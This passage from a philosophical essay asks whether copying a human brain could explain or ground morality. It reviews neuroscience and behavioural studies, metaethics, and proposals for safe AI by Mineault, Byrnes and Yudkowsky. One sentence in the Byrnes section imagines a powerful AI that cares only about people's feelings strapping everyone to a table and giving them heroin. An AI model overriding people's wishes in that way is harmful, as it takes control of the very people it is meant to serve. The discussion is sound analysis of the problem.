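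In January 2026 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues published a serious criticism of this method, known as lesion network mapping. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* explains that each patient's map comes mostly from the same scans of healthy people. When researchers combine many maps, they largely recover the general wiring of a healthy brain, whatever the patients' symptoms. Van den Heuvel's team got almost the same network from randomly placed lesions.

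Defenders of the method reply that careful researchers allow for this by comparing their patients with people whose lesions caused other symptoms. Darby and colleagues made this comparison with four other conditions and found that the pattern for criminality was different. But in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), van den Heuvel says he doesn't think extra tests can repair the method. The dispute doesn't affect Darby's observation that the injuries were scattered, because that came straight from the patients' scans.

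Two related studies have followed. In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 61 lesions in people who then became aggressive or irritable. The lesions fell into two groups with different networks. Both groups had links to regions for self-control, which Darby's network had left out. The study isn't an independent check, because 29 of the patients were also in the earlier research on crime, and Miller and colleagues used the disputed method.

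The other study, from 2025, looked at the nerve fibres that connect distant parts of the brain. Christopher Filley, a neurologist who worked on the study, describes it in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* (2026). His team compared 17 people who had turned to crime after a brain injury with about 700 whose injuries had caused other symptoms. The clearest difference was in the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects a region involved in emotion with one involved in decisions. Dolan (2025) reported on the news site PsyPost that the injuries had damaged this bundle in 71% of the criminals and 14% of the others.

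Those percentages make the bundle look more decisive than it is. The 71% in the criminal group is 12 people, while the 14% in the comparison group is about 100 people who had damage to the same bundle and didn't turn to crime. Even these counts exaggerate the link, because the researchers searched the medical literature for criminals and found only 17. Filley himself says that many people with this damage commit no violent crimes, and that most criminals don't have it.

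The published cases may also be unusual. An expert commenting on Darby's study for the Science Media Centre pointed out that doctors tend to write up a case only if they find a link with a lesion. Patients whose conduct doesn't change after a stroke therefore usually go unreported.

### What people say and what they do

In 2018 Dries Bostyn and colleagues at Ghent University staged a real version of the trolley dilemma. They showed students two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. A machine was about to give the five mice a painful but harmless electric shock. If the student pressed a button within 20 seconds, the single mouse would get the shock instead. Another group of students only read about the choice and said what they would do.

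Of the students who had to decide, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the decision said they would. No mouse received a shock either way. The students had also answered ordinary trolley dilemmas beforehand, and their answers didn't predict whether they pressed the button.

Shocking a mouse is much less serious than killing a person, and some of the students may have guessed that the machine was a fake. Dillon Plunkett and Greene objected that trolley dilemmas were meant to reveal how people think, not to predict behaviour. That defence is reasonable, but it means that researchers need further argument before they can treat evidence from the dilemmas as evidence about conduct.

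People can also behave worse when a moral choice is real than when it is imagined. In 2012 Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let volunteers give up money to spare another person electric shocks. The volunteers kept a good deal more of the money when it was real than when they only imagined the choice.

In 2019 Alain Cohn and colleagues reported an experiment in which their assistants handed in over 17,000 "lost" wallets at the reception desks of hotels, banks, post offices and other places in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case containing a shopping list, a key and business cards with the owner's email address. Some also contained money worth about $13. Overall, 40% of the receptionists given a wallet without money contacted the owner, compared with 51% of those given one with money. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum.

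| Money in the wallet | Receptionists who contacted the owner |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| About $13 | 61% |
| About $94 | 72% |

When Cohn and colleagues asked Americans to predict the results, the respondents expected the opposite, that people would be less honest when there was more money to keep. In a separate survey, people said keeping a wallet with more money in it would feel more like stealing. So if the engineers rerun the woman's morning with more and more cash in the wallet, they shouldn't assume she will eventually keep it. They couldn't rely on her own prediction either.

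Receptionists are at work, and colleagues may be watching, whereas the woman was alone on a platform. The experiment is still much closer to her situation than any brain-imaging study, but we learn almost nothing from it about what went on in the receptionists' heads.

### The hurried seminarians

In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson tested whether helpfulness depends on how much time people have. They asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to give a short talk in a nearby building. Some were to speak about jobs for ministers, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured stranger after two religious men pass by. The researchers told some students they were late, some to go straight over, and some they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

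| What the student had been told | Offered help | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Time to spare | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Go straight over | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Already late | 1 of 10 | 10% |

Darley and Batson's study is too small to prove that circumstances matter and character doesn't, though many writers have retold it as proof of that. If two more of the late students had stopped, the rate of helping among them would have been 30%. Darley and Batson concluded that the subject of the talk made no significant difference, but 10 of the 19 students who were going to talk about the Samaritan helped, compared with 6 of the other 21. Anthony Greenwald argued in 1975 that these figures gave some support to the idea that the parable made people more helpful.

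The late students may not have been callous, either. Darley and Batson thought some were torn between helping the man in the doorway and helping the experimenter, who was depending on them.

Other famous studies from that period have also proved weaker than they looked. Newer research on bystanders is more encouraging. In 2020 Richard Philpot and colleagues examined security-camera footage of 219 public arguments and assaults in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten. This is evidence against the idea that people generally walk past, though it doesn't contradict the finding about hurry, since nobody knows how late the bystanders were.

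Being late affects what someone does only through her brain, but scanning the seminarians' brains the evening before couldn't have shown who was going to be late. A working copy of the woman's brain would be very useful here, because the engineers could put the copy on the platform with ten minutes to spare, then rerun the morning with her train about to leave.

### Bargaining in fifteen societies

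The volunteers in most of these experiments came from a few rich countries. In 2001 Joseph Henrich and a team of anthropologists and economists reported the results of Ultimatum Games played for real money in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers.

In industrial societies, players usually offer the other person a little over 40%. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26% on average and seldom rejected low offers. The people of Lamalera, a whaling village in Indonesia, offered 58%. Some Au and Gnau players in Papua New Guinea turned down offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there puts you in the giver's debt.

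Differences between societies explained these results better than individual traits such as age, sex and wealth, which didn't explain them well. People made larger offers in societies that traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation outside the family. A Lamalera crew, for example, must cooperate to catch a whale and divides the catch by strict rules, while a Machiguenga family can mostly support itself.

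Someone who offers half may be fair-minded or may expect the other player to reject anything less, so the offers don't measure morality alone. Fifteen societies is also a small sample for working out which differences between them matter. But the study is good evidence that what people consider a decent offer depends on where they learned to deal with one another.

The wallet experiment found large differences between countries too, but those are harder to interpret. In China, few receptionists emailed the owner. When Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment there, they also checked on the wallets and found that many people who never sent an email had kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect. Emailing was a poor test of honesty in a place where people thought it was right to look after the wallet.

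### How caring might have evolved

TechTalks' *Will artificial intelligence have a conscience?* summarises the philosopher Patricia Churchland's evolutionary account of why humans care what others think of them and why children learn rules so readily. Warm-blooded animals can feed at night and live in cold places, but they need much more food than cold-blooded ones. That need favoured brains that could learn how to find food. A brain that has to learn so much isn't ready at birth, so mammals are born helpless and survive only if someone looks after them.

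The biologist William Hamilton had worked out in 1964 when natural selection would favour such care. A gene for helping tends to spread if

r × b > c

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the other animal gains, both measured in offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For a mother and her young, r is ½. If feeding them costs her the equivalent of one offspring and gains them three, then ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the gene spreads. For two strangers, r is close to zero, and the rule gives no reason to return a wallet.

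Churchland argues that evolution extended feelings that already existed. Pleasure and pain had made animals look after themselves. In mammals, similar feelings came to reward looking after the young, and later mates, relatives and friends. Humans then learned the norms of their group by imitation, approval and disapproval, using the same reward system. On this account, conscience combines the instinct to care with learned rules about when to care and for whom.

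The account is plausible, and Churchland describes experiments on the brain chemistry of caring in several mammals. But it explains how humans became able to care about strangers much better than it explains why they return lost wallets, which depends largely on learning. Churchland admits that nobody knows what the brain does when it learns to get along in a complicated society.

### What could anyone read from the copy?

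The copied woman has the original's dispositions but not her upbringing, and she has never lived in a town where people trust one another to return lost property. Her circuits also evolved through a long line of mammals whose mothers fed them, though the engineers can copy the circuits without knowing that.

A supporter of copying could reasonably reply that an event from twenty years ago can affect what the woman does this morning only if it left a trace in her, most likely in her brain. A complete copy has all of those traces, so it lacks none of the causes at work on the platform.

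But different histories can leave the same trace. The copy might feel a strong aversion to keeping other people's things, and measuring that aversion won't show whether it came from a strict father, from once losing a wallet, or from an inborn anxious temperament.

The engineers could look for more traces or ask her what she remembers. She would remember a good deal, some of it accurately. But adults remember almost nothing from before about age three, and the cases of Anderson's patients suggest that something important to moral learning may already be under way by then. People are also often wrong about why they do things, as the predictions about wallets show.

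Customs are even harder to read from a single brain. A copy of a Lamalera whaler would expect people to share and would know how whale hunts work, so an investigator might guess that the sharing and the hunting were connected. To test this, she would have to compare him with people who live differently, as Henrich's team did. She could interview copies of people from all 15 societies, but she would learn no more than from interviewing the originals. Churchland's account also relies on comparing mammals with reptiles, fish and insects, so a human brain is only part of the evidence she needs.

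One experiment on copies could show where moral dispositions come from. Engineers could run a copy of an infant's brain many times and give each run a different upbringing. They would need a model that learns as a child does, and Shiu's fly model can't learn at all. They would also need simulated parents, playmates and neighbours realistic enough to bring up a child. Some copies would have to be raised in homes the researchers expected to make them dishonest, which would be an ethical problem if the copies were conscious.

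## Can facts about the brain show why an act is right?

Facts about the brain can't show by themselves why an act is right, but they can give people grounds to distrust some of their moral beliefs. The Scottish philosopher David Hume described the difficulty of drawing moral conclusions from facts in 1740, in the last book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He noticed that writers on morality would start by saying what is the case, then suddenly switch to saying what people ought to do, without explaining how they got from one to the other.

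Suppose the engineers have a complete description of the brain of the woman who returned the wallet, from the moment she noticed it until she gave it back. They might work out that picturing the owner's distress made her walk to his address, but not that she ought to have gone. For that they need another premise, such as "people ought to return lost property when they easily can", which they can't get from a description of neurons. The description may well show that she believes this premise, but a description of someone who believes in "finders keepers" would show that belief just as clearly.

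Philosophers disagree about how far Hume's point extends. The Neuroethics Blog's *What Can Neuroscience Tell Us About Ethics?* calls the point contentious, but accepts that it seems true at least of demonstrative arguments, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Even there, the logician Arthur Prior found an awkward case in 1960. If tea-drinking is common in England, then either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The argument is valid because an "either/or" statement is true whenever one half is true, but it doesn't show how anyone ought to treat New Zealanders.

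Charles Pigden later pointed out that the gap isn't unique to morality. You also can't draw a substantial conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs. Hume's observation therefore doesn't prove that moral facts are mysterious or that there aren't any. But anyone who argues from facts about the brain to a moral conclusion has to supply a moral premise, and it's then an open question how much the facts about the brain contribute.

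### Greene's argument and Berker's objection

Joshua Greene, whose imaging experiments started much of the research on moral judgement, accepts Hume's gap. Greene (2003) calls the distinction between "is" and "ought" sharp and crucial, but thinks neuroscience can prompt people to re-evaluate their values. He and the philosopher Peter Singer have used it to attack deontological intuitions, such as the feeling that you mustn't push the stranger off the footbridge. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out their main argument roughly as follows:

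1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a harm is "personal", as pushing someone is.
2. Whether a harm is personal makes no moral difference.
3. So this processing responds to something that makes no moral difference.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike utilitarian ones, carry no moral weight.

The second step is a moral premise, so the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is" alone, the inference Hume questioned. Singer defends this premise by asking why it should matter whether a killer used a method available a million years ago or one invented in the last two centuries.

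Berker separates this argument from some worse ones that are easy to confuse with it. One is that emotions rely on mental shortcuts, and that shortcuts are unreliable. But psychologists can call a shortcut unreliable in probability problems because they already know the right answers, and ethics has no agreed list of right answers. Some shortcuts also never fail, such as adding a number's digits to see whether it is divisible by three. Dismissing deontological intuitions as products of evolution is no better, since the ability to weigh consequences evolved too.

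Berker's main objection to the better argument is that its moral premise makes the neuroscience unnecessary. If it doesn't matter morally whether a harm is personal, then judgements that depend on this are suspect whichever part of the brain produces them. Deleting the word "emotional" from the argument therefore doesn't weaken it. The argument depends on which features of a situation people respond to and whether those features are morally important, and people can consider the second question without brain scans.

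He also doubts that the argument works on its own terms. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. You can save them by pushing the tray round, but it will hit and kill a bystander. This is a personal harm by Greene's original definition, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. So something else must explain at least part of the objection to pushing the stranger, and it may not seem trivial once someone identifies it. Deontologists could also reverse the argument and say that utilitarian intuitions ignore something important, such as that the stranger has a life of his own and isn't there for other people to use.

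Berker accepts that neuroscience can provide hints. For example, a brain region that is active during a certain type of dilemma might be one that usually helps people tell intended acts from accidents. Researchers could then check whether intention explains people's judgements about those dilemmas. He compares this to a friend suggesting a theorem to try in a proof. The suggestion may be invaluable, but the finished proof doesn't depend on it.

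### Greene's reply

Greene first answered in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010), which he marked as work in progress. He agrees that his argument depends on a moral premise, but denies that the science therefore contributes nothing. Suppose researchers find that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. Together with the premise that race ought to be irrelevant, this finding shows that some of those decisions are unfair. The moral premise is essential, but someone with only that premise wouldn't know that any of the decisions were unfair.

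Greene is right about this. But he also says his argument was never about brain scans alone, since scans are only one kind of evidence for his psychological theory. That concedes a good deal to Berker. If the woman with the wallet would have returned it to an owner with an English name but not to one with a Nigerian name, this would be a reason to distrust her judgement about returning things. The engineers could discover this without understanding any of the copy's circuits, by changing the name on the card and seeing whether the copy still returns the wallet.

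The jury example also relies on a value that most people already hold. In a fuller reply, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene tried to show that science can challenge people's values too. He describes two relatives, Joe and Jane, who are separated in childhood, meet again later, fall in love and take precautions against having children. Many people feel that this is wrong. Greene supposes that the feeling evolved to prevent birth defects, which are not a concern here. If people have no other reason to condemn Joe and Jane, he says, they ought not to do so.

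Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, replies that the evolutionary explanation of the feeling is irrelevant. If there is a good reason to condemn all incest, such as damage to families, the feeling's origin doesn't weaken that reason. If there is no good reason, people should probably stop condemning Joe and Jane, wherever the feeling came from.

Lott's reply is convincing to anyone who agrees that a feeling alone is no reason to condemn people. But many philosophers treat a strong intuition as some evidence that an act is wrong, even if they can't yet say why. To them, it would matter if the feeling turned out to be a response to a danger that doesn't exist in this case.

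### Unfamiliar problems

Even if personal force makes no moral difference, it doesn't follow that people are wrong about the footbridge case. They might be too sensitive to personal force when they refuse to push the stranger, or not sensitive enough to the killing when they divert the trolley. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, note that Greene recognises this. He therefore offers a second argument, in which he compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode.

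Automatic settings, including emotional reactions, work well on problems that a person's own experience, culture or evolution has prepared them for. Greene says it would take a "cognitive miracle" for these settings to work well on unfamiliar problems, so people should rely more on conscious reasoning for those. Since his dual-process theory ties utilitarian judgements to conscious reasoning, he concludes that people should lean towards utilitarian answers to unfamiliar problems. He counts climate change and global poverty among them.

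Lost property is a very familiar moral problem, so this argument gives the woman no reason to distrust her first reaction to the wallet. The footbridge case is harder to classify, because runaway trolleys are a recent danger but people have pushed one another to their deaths throughout history.

Many deontologists also reason at great length. Greene replies that they mostly use reasoning to defend conclusions they have reached by intuition. But utilitarians also need a starting premise, such as the conviction that everybody's welfare counts equally, and it isn't obvious that they can reach it by conscious reasoning alone.

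Dale and Gawronski attack the psychology. The standard dilemmas, they point out, don't distinguish people who want to save more lives from people who simply tend to approve of doing something. They use a mathematical model with three numbers between 0 and 1. C measures sensitivity to consequences, N measures sensitivity to moral norms, and I measures a general preference for doing nothing. If a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the chance that someone approves of it is

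C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

In other words, she may approve because of the consequences. If they don't decide the matter, the norm may lead her to refuse. If the norm doesn't decide it either, she goes by her general preference for acting or not acting. When the act would do more harm than good, the consequences count against it, and the chance is only (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). Here are two imaginary people:

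| | C | N | I | Approves if the act does more good than harm | Approves if it does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 55% | 15% |
| Evan | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 55% | 45% |

A study that used only ordinary trolley dilemmas would make Dora and Evan look equally utilitarian, although Evan hardly cares about the consequences. In 2017 Gawronski and colleagues reported that a distracting task made people more inclined to do nothing, but not less sensitive to consequences. If this is right, it counts against Greene's claim that utilitarian judgements depend especially on conscious effort, though he can still point to the studies of brain-damaged patients.

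The dispute over Berker's original objection also continues. Königs (2018) finds it unclear whether Greene's argument for utilitarianism needs the neuroscience. Greene (2017) suggests that some intuitions people experience as the voice of duty may only reflect the limits of emotional learning. He still thinks moral philosophers need to understand how intuitions work.

### Morality as problem-solving and as skill

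Patricia Churchland has a more ambitious view of what biology can contribute. She grounds morality in the need to solve the problems of living together, as well as in the attachment and reward learning that she uses to explain how caring evolved. According to TechTalks, she thinks moral norms emerge from social tension as practical solutions. She thinks honesty remains admirable even though it began with warm-blooded animals' need for food.

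In her 2011 book *Braintrust*, Patricia Churchland agrees with Hume that nobody can deduce an "ought" from an "is", but denies that people usually decide what to do by deduction. She argues that they weigh what they know, what they care about and what is likely to happen, then look for the best available solution. For example, the people of a town want their lost things back, but don't want to spend whole afternoons looking for the owners of things they find. They might try a lost-property office and keep it if it works. Churchland also points out that Hume himself traced morality to human feelings.

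Churchland's account describes well how people reach many moral decisions, but it leaves out whose problems count. Unlike a lost-property office, which solves a problem for everyone in the town, slavery solved a problem for slave-owners, who also weighed up what they knew and cared about. To criticise their solution, Churchland needs to say that the slaves' interests mattered whether or not the owners cared about them. She is right that honesty's humble origins are no reason to reject it, but they are no reason to value it either, since hostility to strangers may be just as old.

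In *Rules*, Paul Churchland argues that moral knowledge is a trained skill, like playing basketball, rather than a set of rules. Chimpanzees will scold a youngster that steals food from an infant, though they have no language to state a rule in. A relative of Churchland's, Aunt Betty, lost all her language after a stroke and could no longer understand a rule, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly.

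He thinks the brain stores this skill in the strengths of its connections. He illustrates this with a small artificial network in which 4,096 input units represent a picture of a face. Each connects to 80 units in a middle layer, making 327,680 connections. Training adjusts their strengths until the network can sort faces by five emotions, without anyone giving it a rule about mouths or eyebrows. He says a child learns in much the same way to recognise a classmate taking someone's banana as theft, and to respond at once.

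Aunt Betty is good evidence that people can use moral knowledge without putting it into words, though she learned it with the help of language. Churchland's other main example is weaker. A congressman who wanted courthouses to display the Ten Commandments could name only three of them on television. That doesn't show he wasn't following rules, because most people follow rules of grammar they couldn't state.

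Churchland denies that he is trying to deduce moral rules from neuroscience. He compares morality with science. Understanding how scientists' brains work wouldn't tell anyone which theories are true, and scientists would still have to test them. Similarly, people have to keep learning how to live together, though knowing more about the brain might help them do it better.

Treating moral knowledge as a skill avoids Hume's objection, but a skill needs a standard of success. Basketball has a score, and scientists can compare a prediction with an experiment. A pickpocket's neural connections also store a skill, so being well trained isn't enough to make someone's acts right. If Churchland is correct, a copy of Aunt Betty's brain would have all her moral knowledge, but building it might not make the engineers any better at sharing out pastries fairly.

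### Reasons and persons

In *My Brain and I* (The New Atlantis, 2014), the philosopher Roger Scruton opposes Patricia Churchland's project. He argues that people are accountable to one another, meaning they can ask each other for reasons and have to give them. If the wallet's owner asks the woman why she came, "I thought you'd be worried" answers the question, but "My motor neurons fired" doesn't, even if it is true. Scruton thinks words such as "responsible" and "guilty" belong to this exchange between persons and have no place in a description of neurons.

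He doesn't believe in a separate soul inside the brain. He compares a person to a melody, which isn't something added to the sounds, although a complete list of their frequencies wouldn't tell you what someone hears in them as music. He calls his view cognitive dualism, meaning that there is one reality but two ways of understanding it, neither of which can replace the other.

Scruton complains that evolutionary writers use the word "altruism" for anything that helps another organism and harms the one acting. The word therefore covers both a soldier ant that marches into flames and an officer who throws himself on a grenade to save his men. Only the officer understands what he is giving up and why. Scruton adds that if the officer's moral reasons are enough to explain his act, the genetic explanation is trivial. This goes too far, because evolution might explain how humans became able to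 sacrifice themselves for others, while the officer's reasons explain why he did so that day.

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard explains why no one could learn what to do from even a perfect science of behaviour. In "Morality as Freedom" (1989), she asks you to imagine knowing that a device in your brain determines everything you do and think. You would still have to decide what to do today, and you could only do so by considering your reasons. If the engineers told the woman that their copy had returned the wallet, she could predict that she would return it too, but she would still need a reason to do so.

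In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard considers a theory that traces morality to an instinct for preserving the species. Even if the theory perfectly explained why people make sacrifices, someone facing a moral demand to give up her life could accept it and still wonder whether she ought to obey the instinct.

Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) raises a difficulty for this side of the debate. A person can have two good reasons for an act and act on only one of them. The woman who returned the wallet might have known that the owner would be worried and also that he might give her a reward. Davidson argues that the reason a person acts on is the one that causes the act. If so, the reasons belong to her as a person, but facts about her brain help to show which one she acted on. If the copy returned the wallet only when it expected a reward, that would be good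 evidence against her claim that she acted out of concern, and people might think less of her.

### What if there is no moral truth to find?

How much a copy could reveal also depends on what morality is. Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, studying the woman's brain to find out whether she acted rightly is like studying a bookkeeper's brain to find out what 7 + 5 is. A complete record of his brain would explain why he wrote 12, and one of a careless colleague's brain would explain why she wrote 13, but neither would show which answer is correct.

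Some realists identify rightness with a natural fact, such as the fact that an act relieves suffering. Even then, the engineers would have to look beyond the finder, because most of the suffering she relieved was the owner's.

Knowing where a belief came from can still make it reasonable to doubt it. Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo. If you found out you had been given this pill, you would have reason to doubt the belief, though this wouldn't show who won. Joyce thinks evolution gives us a similar reason to doubt our moral beliefs. Animals that were wrong about where the lions were tended to die, but parents who felt they ought to feed their children had more surviving descendants whether or not they were right. Sharon Street argues that this is a serious problem for realism in particular. Berker finds neither argument convincing.

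Constructivists hold that moral truths are the results of reasoning in the right way. T. M. Scanlon says that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. An owner could reasonably reject a principle that let finders keep wallets they could easily return. You test that claim by looking for good objections to it, and studying the finder's brain does not help. But Street, another constructivist, thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on the values she already holds. A complete copy of her brain would have those values, so engineers who could read them would know where to start, though they would still have to work out what those values give her reason to do. They might also have to accept that a thief whose values are consistent has every reason to keep the wallet, which Korsgaard would deny.

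Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact about the act. Hume came close to this view. He told readers to examine a wilful murder and look for the vice in it. He said they would find motives, passions and thoughts, but never the vice until they looked into themselves and noticed their own disapproval.

According to a forum summary of his doctoral thesis, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth About Morality*, Greene also rejects moral realism and offers utilitarianism as a way to discuss public issues. If there is no independent moral truth, an unreliable intuition can't be one that misses it, so it is harder to say what he means by "unreliable". He could mean that the intuition leads to bad results, but deontologists and utilitarians disagree about which results are bad and how much results matter.

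If expressivists are right, engineers could learn more about morality from a copy than they could if any of the other views were right, because the woman's moral judgement consists of attitudes that a complete copy would share. With enough experiments, they could find out how strongly she disapproves of keeping the wallet and whether she would feel the same if the owner were rich or cruel. They could also find out whether her disapproval rests on a mistake, such as thinking that the wallet holds the owner's last cash, and which of her attitudes she would give up if she noticed that two of them conflicted.

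Engineers who copied a woman's brain and fully understood the copy would know everything about what it is for her to judge that returning a wallet is right. They still wouldn't have shown that she is right, because on the view that calling an act right expresses the speaker's approval, an engineer who agrees with her is expressing his own approval, which he won't find in her brain. A copy of a thief's brain could give him an equally full account of someone who approves of keeping wallets.

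He could settle the matter with a brain scanner only if "right" meant "what I approve of". The woman and the thief would then each be correct about their own attitudes, and they wouldn't be disagreeing about the wallet.

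## Is it enough to copy moral behaviour without understanding it?

Copying moral behaviour without understanding it may be enough for a machine used only in circumstances where people have tested it. But such copying is a poor reason to trust a machine that its makers later speed up, duplicate, modify or put in charge of something important.

Someone who mainly wants safe machines might not mind that copying a brain explains nothing. People trust a woman who returns a lost wallet even though they don't know how her brain works. If a copy of her behaves as decently as she does, its makers may not need to know why. Similarly, patients took aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain.

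### Copying for safety

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) examine whether brains could be a model for safe AI. They point out that humans can cope with unfamiliar situations, work out what others mean and cooperate. They think evolution built constraints into the brain that let people learn from a society and take part in it, and that engineers who understood those constraints might be able to give them to machines. Like Ying and colleagues, they also see an advantage in machines whose intelligence is familiar to people.

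They review eight proposals, only some of which involve copying.

| Proposal | What the builders would do | Mainly copying or understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed brain models | Simulate a brain from its wiring and recordings of its activity | Copying |
| Embodied digital twins | Train a model to predict brain activity and behaviour, then give it a virtual body | Copying |
| Training on brain data | Adjust an existing AI so that it represents things more as people do | Copying |
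| Evolutionary curriculum | Train AI on a series of challenges like those of natural evolution | Copying a history, not a brain |
| Sensory systems | Model the senses, find out what makes them reliable, and build that into AI | Copying, then understanding |
| Cognitive architectures | Scale up mathematical theories of human reasoning | Understanding |
| The brain's loss functions | Infer what learning in the brain optimises | Understanding |
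| Interpretability | Use the methods of neuroscience to look inside AI systems | Understanding |

Mineault and colleagues expect detailed simulations of whole brains to be many years away and very inefficient. Like Farisco and colleagues, they warn that "naive replication" would reproduce human weaknesses too. Copying an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, wouldn't avoid the difficulty, because it raises hard questions about identity and values. A copy could also misbehave if its builders got a physical detail wrong or gave it different experiences, since even identical twins can lead very different lives.

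Mineault and colleagues would rather copy selected abilities, such as reliable perception, cooperation and theory of mind. But an ability that is useful for cooperation may be just as useful for harm. A con artist needs to understand other minds at least as well as a nurse does. To copy only what makes people safe, engineers would need a good understanding of how the ability connects with a person's motives. Mineault and colleagues don't think theory alone is enough either, because nobody can yet predict which properties of the brain matter for safety, and a tidy theory might leave one out.

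### Byrnes and the circuits for compassion

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, wants to know how the brain produces compassion, friendship, spite and a sense of justice. In his preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which he first posted online in 2024, he looks for an answer that someone could write down almost as a computer program, and that fits people's behaviour, their evolution and the neurons involved. This is reverse-engineering rather than replication, since success would mean understanding the mechanism.

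Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out more or less random and learns everything a person knows. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions and drives specified by genes, such as the unpleasantness of pain.

This division creates a puzzle. A woman's idea that the owner of a wallet is worried consists of some pattern of activity in her cortex. She learned that pattern during her life, so no gene can have specified it in advance. Yet it somehow sets off an innate reaction, such as sympathy. Byrnes proposes that this happens in four steps:

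1. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another human".
2. A learning circuit picks up which thoughts tend to occur along with that signal. Eventually a thought can switch the signal on when nobody is there, as a name on a card might.
3. The signal briefly draws attention away from the woman's own bodily sensations. If her cortex represents distress at that moment, the steering subsystem treats it as the other person's distress.
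4. If she likes him, his distress is unpleasant for her and his pleasure is rewarding. If she hates him, the effects are reversed and she enjoys his misfortune.

Attention also helps the circuit in the second step learn the right things. If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about a singer, you need to learn to fear spiders, not singers. Byrnes thinks that the brainstem forces your attention onto the spider, and that the circuit learns only while you are attending to what you see.

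He thinks the same mechanism makes people want others to like them. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about you, so it often rewards you for the pleasure they feel when they think of you. On this account, the woman might return the wallet because she pictures the owner's relief or because she pictures him thinking well of her.

The evidence is much better for some of these steps than others. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learning circuit, and fairly confident about the reading of other people's feelings. He calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". In *Social drives 1*, a later essay, he describes the neuron groups involved as hypothesised. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, from an introductory series, he says he is only indicating the kind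 of mechanism researchers should look for.

The shift of attention in the third step would last a fraction of a second, too briefly for people to notice, so nobody can confirm it by introspection. To test the first step, Byrnes suggests finding a face detector in the brainstem, tracing its outputs, and checking whether each target carries the signal. He guesses that the signal is somewhere in the hypothalamus. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* praises his division of the brain as a remarkable synthesis, but its author was not a sceptic, having already proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific goals into the brain's learning.

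Even an unproven mechanism illustrates what understanding could offer. Byrnes would happily leave bloodlust and status-seeking out of machines. He also thinks sympathy alone isn't enough, because a powerful machine that cared only about how people felt might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He hopes that something like the human desire for approval, which can develop into pride in being honest and respecting other people's wishes, would counteract this. A designer who knew how these drives worked could try different combinations, but someone who had simply copied a brain would get all of them at their original strengths.

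### Yudkowsky's division of labour

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, wanted to take values from human brains, but not intelligence. On 11 December 2008, during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he posted a list of his positions called "What I Think, If Not Why". In a comment on the post, he told a reader that anyone creating intelligence should try to make it rational, not human.

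Yudkowsky thought that human brains were the only physical place where human morality was written down, though he didn't think an act was right because his brain approved of it. He therefore thought builders should create an intelligence using principles that don't depend on the brain, then direct it to learn the content of morality from people. It could do this by scanning brains or by studying what he called their "causal shadows", such as people's writing.

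Yudkowsky wanted the machine to work out what people's values would become if they reflected on them properly, and to act on whatever those values had most in common. He did not want it to copy one decent person or to be programmed with its builders' opinions. He also said that testing could never be enough to guarantee that a machine had the right values.

Hanson replied that the builders would still be imposing one of their own values, a preference for this procedure, and that other people might regard it as an act of war. Yudkowsky answered that someone who divides a pie fairly isn't doing the same thing as someone who takes it all, even though both are acting on their values. That is a good answer, but people disagree about what counts as dividing fairly or reflecting properly, and a complete record of everyone's brain wouldn't settle that disagreement.

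Language models have since learned from people's writing, as he suggested a machine might, but they get their intelligence from much the same material as their morality, which he didn't recommend. AI developers built them even though no one had the theory of intelligence he wanted first.

### Kindness and cruelty in the same brain

The most obvious objection to copying people is that they are cruel as well as kind. Tyler's *Against Whole Brain Emulation* gives this as one of several reasons to reject emulation as a safe route to intelligent machines, along with people's tendency to get angry and have breakdowns. Tyler also doubts that anyone would buy a toilet-cleaning robot that wanted to move to Australia and become a television star.

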